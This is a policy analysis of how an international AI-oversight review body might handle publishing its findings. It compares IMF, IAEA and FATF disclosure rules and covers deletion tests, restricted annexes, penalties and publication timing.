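The report is final on 1 June. Under the IMF's rule that is the date of the Board meeting, under the IAEA's the date of the covering letter, and under the FATF's the date of adoption. If the government does not object, the public reads this:

| Finding | IMF rule, by 15 June | IAEA rule, from 30 August | FATF rule, about 13 July |
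|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No power to demand tests | In full | In full | In full, with a rating |
| 2. Too few staff | In full | In full | In full, with a rating |
| 3. Weight protection never inspected | In full, because neither deletion test fits | In full, if the host let the team look at security | In full, unless the state gets the draft softened |
| 4. Late incident report | Perhaps without the developer's name | In full, unless the host had marked it as confidential | Perhaps without the developer's name |
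| 5. Licensing plan | Without the start date and other details | In full | In full, unless the state gets it out of the draft |
| 6. Joint rehearsals | In full | In full | In full |

The licensing plan is the only finding that clearly fits one of the IMF's deletion tests. Developers that knew the start date could rush to finish large training runs before it. The test covers operational details, so the IMF could delete the date and the size of run that needs a licence. It would probably leave in the government's intention to license developers.

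The IMF's tests do not protect the third finding, because they concern market reactions rather than theft. Under the IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026), market-sensitive material is normally specific, factual or highly detailed, and staff's own judgements seldom qualify, so an argument that the developers' shares would fall would probably fail. A government worried about spies would have to accept publication of the finding or veto the whole report. If it chose the veto, the public would get a notice but none of the six findings, not even the harmless one about rehearsals.

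The IMF has a rule that could apply to the late incident report, but it is not very suitable. Members need not give the IMF information detailed enough to reveal the affairs of individual companies. If they provide such information in confidence, the IMF can remove it from a report before publication, normally even if it has already leaked. Under this rule, the developer's name could be removed from the report if it came from the regulator's files, without anyone having to consider whether the public should know which company had reported late.

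Under the IAEA's rule, the government releases everything or nothing. The long wait's one advantage is that the government could announce its licensing plan over the summer, before the report appears. But the team might never have made the third finding, because the IAEA's current reviews include the module on the link between safety and nuclear security only if the host asks for it.

Under the FATF's rule, the reviewed government would have no veto, but other governments would receive the draft on 20 April, six weeks before adoption and 12 weeks before the public sees it. FATF members share an interest in catching money launderers, so wide circulation does them little harm. In an AI review, some members would be rivals, and one of them could use those 12 weeks to look for a way into the developers' systems. The FATF's procedures have no test for deciding whether to withhold a finding from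 a member state that might misuse it.

### What the public and other governments would read

A body reviewing AI oversight could build its own rule from parts of these three. One part is a public summary with ratings, which legislators could quote even when some details have to stay secret. However, a government could offer the summary as a substitute for the report. In the year to March 2003, 52 percent of developing countries let the IMF publish their Article IV reports, while about two-thirds agreed to a short summary, according to *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports* (2003). The reviewers should therefore write the summary themselves, and the government should have no right to refuse it.

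A government could also protect its ratings by keeping its weakest areas out of the review. The summary should list each excluded topic as "not reviewed", so that a missing rating is as visible as a bad one. The first reviews would be safer if they rated only what reviewers can check against a clear standard, such as whether the regulator has a particular legal power.

A restricted annex lets reviewers describe a weakness precisely enough for someone to fix it without revealing it to thieves. In the disclosure model described earlier, the annex lowers the chance of publication only for the findings placed in it. Governments would be tempted to fill it with embarrassing findings, so each item in the annex should have a matching sentence in the public text. For the third finding, the public would read that the regulator had never inspected the protection of model weights, and the annex would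 list the systems nobody had checked.

Opening the annex to every member state would let them confirm that nothing had been withheld merely because it was embarrassing, but it would also give rivals the details. The IMF has a narrower arrangement for its safeguards assessments, which examine central banks' controls. Only the central bank and the Board director who represents the country get the full report, and the rest of the Board gets a summary. An AI body could let only the reviewed state and a small panel read the annex. It could tell other members just how many findings the annex contained and what they were about, but those members would have to trust the panel.

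### Who may cut what

Deletion tests save a government from having to choose between publishing one dangerous paragraph and withholding the whole report. Three tests would cover most of the difficult material in an AI review:

- The passage describes an unrepaired weakness in enough detail to help an attacker.
- It would disclose a trade secret, as the law defines one.
- It gives operational details of an unannounced policy, and early release would defeat the policy.

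In each case, the information must not already be public. Embarrassment to the developer would not be enough for a late incident report to pass any of these tests, although the law might still protect the regulator's file.

Governments can stretch even narrow tests. *IMF Modifies Disclosure Policy to Address Deletions, Delay* (2005) describes an internal review which found that more than a third of published reports "incorporate substantive changes" made at governments' request. Most of the editing was for market sensitivity, and it often removed the IMF's own assessments and policy recommendations. The IMF now forbids deleting loan conditions, with a narrow exception. An AI body could likewise forbid deleting any rating or recommendation. Reviewers would then have to write recommendations that were safe to publish, which they can usually do by leaving out the technical detail.

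The reviewed state shouldn't decide on its own deletion requests, because it might treat embarrassing findings as dangerous. At the IMF, the Managing Director has delegated most of these decisions to the head of a staff department, and management steps in when staff and a government disagree. Staff must also tell the government why they rejected a deletion. An AI body with a small secretariat might prefer a panel of officials with security clearance, most of them from other countries. A government could still flood the panel with requests or refuse to let its members see the evidence. A deadline would help with both problems if passages stayed in unless the government justified deleting them in time.

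Letting members vote on what to delete from a report could favour the strongest states. In SCSP's proposed forum, each state would have votes in proportion to the number of large AI developers in its jurisdiction, with a minimum of one. The country with the most developers would therefore have the most votes on deletions, as well as the most secrets to protect. It should at least have no vote on its own report.

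The IMF also lets a member request the deletion of a passage about itself in another country's report, under the same tests. An AI review body would need a similar procedure, because a review of Britain could easily mention an American developer.

### Refusal, delay and penalties

A public notice prevents a government from withholding a report unnoticed. The IMF uses standard wording for its notices and does not consult the government about them. Each notice normally stays on the country's web page until the IMF publishes the report. A notice reveals very little that a government would want to keep secret, so even a state with many secrets could accept one.

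A state could avoid the notice by stalling the review before there is a final report to withhold. An AI body could respond by publishing its schedule of visits and marking the late ones. Similarly, when the IMF publishes individual pages on several countries in one document, it still lists a member that objects to publication of its page among the countries it analysed.

Publishing a withheld weakness once it is repaired, or after a fixed period, prevents permanent secrecy. If publication depended only on repair, a government could leave the weakness unfixed forever or claim a repair it had not made. A fixed period alone might expose a weakness that an honest regulator needed more time to fix. It would be better to publish at whichever comes first, have the panel confirm the repair, and require the government to justify any extension. If publication is long delayed, the IMF may re-examine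 an approved deletion to check whether the material is still sensitive. Trade secrets need the same re-examination rather than a fixed end date, because they may stay valuable for years.

The last part is a penalty for refusing publication. An IMF borrower that withdraws its consent after the Board meeting can generally expect no recommendation for its next loan review while the report stays unpublished. The members of an AI body might be able to withhold something else of value, such as advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with a certified system of AI regulation should be allowed to import these chips. Countries that block their reports could also be denied imports.

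Such a penalty would be strong against a country that imports its chips and weak against one whose companies control the supply. It could also make reports less candid, because a government that can't risk refusing publication has more reason to contest the draft. A milder penalty would bar a state that withholds its own report from reading other countries' confidential material or sending reviewers. This would matter most to governments that wanted to learn from the others, although they might get the same information from an ally.

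Under these rules, most of the invented report would come out on 15 June if the body adopted the IMF's 14-day period. The findings on legal powers, staff and rehearsals would appear in full, with ratings for the first two. On the protection of weights, the report would state only that nobody had inspected it, and would withhold the details until a repair or a set date such as 1 December. It would omit the licensing plan's start date and threshold until the government announced them. It would say that a developer had reported an incident to the regulator 40 days late, and the panel would have to decide whether any law required it to leave out the developer's name.

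### Whether 90 days is too long for AI

The IMF publishes reports that are more than 90 days old in a "low-profile manner" so that nobody mistakes them for news. AI developers can replace their best models in fewer than 90 days. The table uses successive releases in two series, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Model | Release date | Days until the next in the series | Would a 90-day clock starting on the release date outlast it? |
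|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 97 | No |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 29 | Yes, by 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 111 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 | Yes, by 17 days |

The clock also starts only once the report is finished. Suppose an IAEA-style visit had ended on the day OpenAI released GPT-5. If the host had taken three weeks to comment and the IAEA two months to finish the report, the 90 days would have run out on 26 January 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. With a 14-day clock, the report would have come out on 11 November, the day before GPT-5.1. Under the FATF's timetable, which allows at least 29 weeks between visit and Plenary and six more before publication, it would have come out in April 2026 at the earliest.

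But some releases matter more to a regulator than others. Belfield assumed in 2024 that the few companies capable of the largest training runs would do them only once or twice a year. If a regulator needs to rethink its tests only after such a run, a 90-day delay is tolerable.

Most of the six findings would still hold either way. A gap in legal powers remains until parliament acts, and a failure to inspect weight protection remains until somebody inspects it, whatever developers release in the meantime. Judgements about technical ability go out of date much faster. If reviewers wrote that the regulator's staff could competently test the current models, that statement might wrongly reassure readers six months later.

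Shortening the publication deadline would therefore help less than dating the evidence. Each technical finding should name the models that the regulator was dealing with at the time. The government could attach a short update on what had changed, separate from the reviewers' text and marked as unchecked. The IMF similarly bars governments from using corrections to add later information, but lets them respond in a statement alongside the report. Follow-up visits should also come sooner. The IAEA suggests two to four years after the first mission, which would be far too late to find out whether a regulator could test new models.

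### Confidential first rounds or publication from the start

The main argument for keeping the first reviews confidential is that they may not be very good. The reviewers would have no detailed standard to apply, and an unfair public judgement could put other governments off joining. The argument against is that many countries are still writing their AI laws and setting up their regulators, so confidentiality would keep the findings from their parliaments when the findings would be most useful.

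The IMF's history shows that a body can gradually publish more of its reports. When the IMF chose presumed over mandatory publication in 2003, 52 percent of developing countries were publishing their Article IV reports, up from 47 percent a year earlier, according to *IMF Decides Against Mandatory Disclosure of Article IV Reports*. Twenty years later, the IMF published 98 percent of country reports on emerging and developing economies, although that figure includes borrowers. But the IMF never made publication mandatory, and an AI body that began with confidential reviews could not count on its members to change the rule later.

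A promise to publish the first round on a fixed date would be firmer if governments made it before they knew their results. They could agree to publish summaries at once and the full reports after 18 months, subject to the deletion tests. The delay would give reviewers time to correct inconsistent judgements between countries, but some of the findings would be old before outsiders could use them.

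Governments of countries with leading AI developers would find confidential first rounds easier to accept. They could influence the standard while it was still vague and see whether the body kept information confidential. They would worry most about the reviewers and the other members, so they would probably insist on approving individual reviewers and limiting who could read the annex.

Rival countries would need something in return for accepting publication from the start, most likely access to each other's reports. The United States might want to know how seriously China supervises its developers, and China might want the same information about the United States. Neither would want to publish first, so the body could review several such countries in the same period and release their reports on the same day. No country would then have to trust the others to publish after it did. A country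 might still refuse if it expected its report to compare badly with the others.

Smaller AI powers have other reasons to go first. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the British prime minister wants his country to act as an "honest broker" on AI. He could make Britain more convincing in that role by inviting a review of its AI oversight and promising to publish it. A published pilot would also show other governments what such a report looks like and how much the reviewers had to leave out.

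### Many members or few

A large group of countries would probably have to accept a weak rule, such as presumed publication with a veto, but it could include the countries whose oversight matters most. SCSP wants China in its forum even if disagreement prevents the members from acting, because China might otherwise bring other countries together under rival rules. SCSP would also admit any state that hosts a sufficiently large developer, even one outside the G20.

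States with leading developers could accept a weak rule fairly easily, since each would keep control of its own report. But they might join, veto publication and still claim credit for being reviewed. Mandatory notices and a public summary that no member could refuse would each limit this.

A few like-minded countries could start sooner and agree to publish by default. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group and expanding it later, partly because a small group may help a larger one agree. But the countries willing to join early would probably be those with the least to hide. If none of them hosted a leading developer, their reports could describe well-run regulators that oversee very little frontier AI.

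A small group would need something the leading states wanted in order to attract them. If it included large markets, it could require certification from anyone selling AI there. Trager and colleagues would also require each member to write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be the default, and members would have to act together to stop it. A leading state could still retaliate with its own restrictions, particularly if the group's members depended on its models.

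Chips offer less leverage over the leader. Belfield notes that many steps in producing advanced chips depend on only one to three companies worldwide. The governments with authority over those companies could demand publication from others but would be hard to pressure themselves. They might accept a strong rule to get everyone else to accept it, but only if they thought foreign oversight was a bigger risk to them than having their own exposed.

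One body can also have both kinds of membership. All members could accept the summary and the notice, and those that wanted to could also commit in advance to publishing every full report. The IMF already applies different terms to different members, since some insist on explicit consent before publication and borrowers face a stronger presumption that their reports will be published. In an AI body, governments that made the stronger commitment could require it of any country whose developers they buy AI systems from, which would give other members a commercial reason to make it too.
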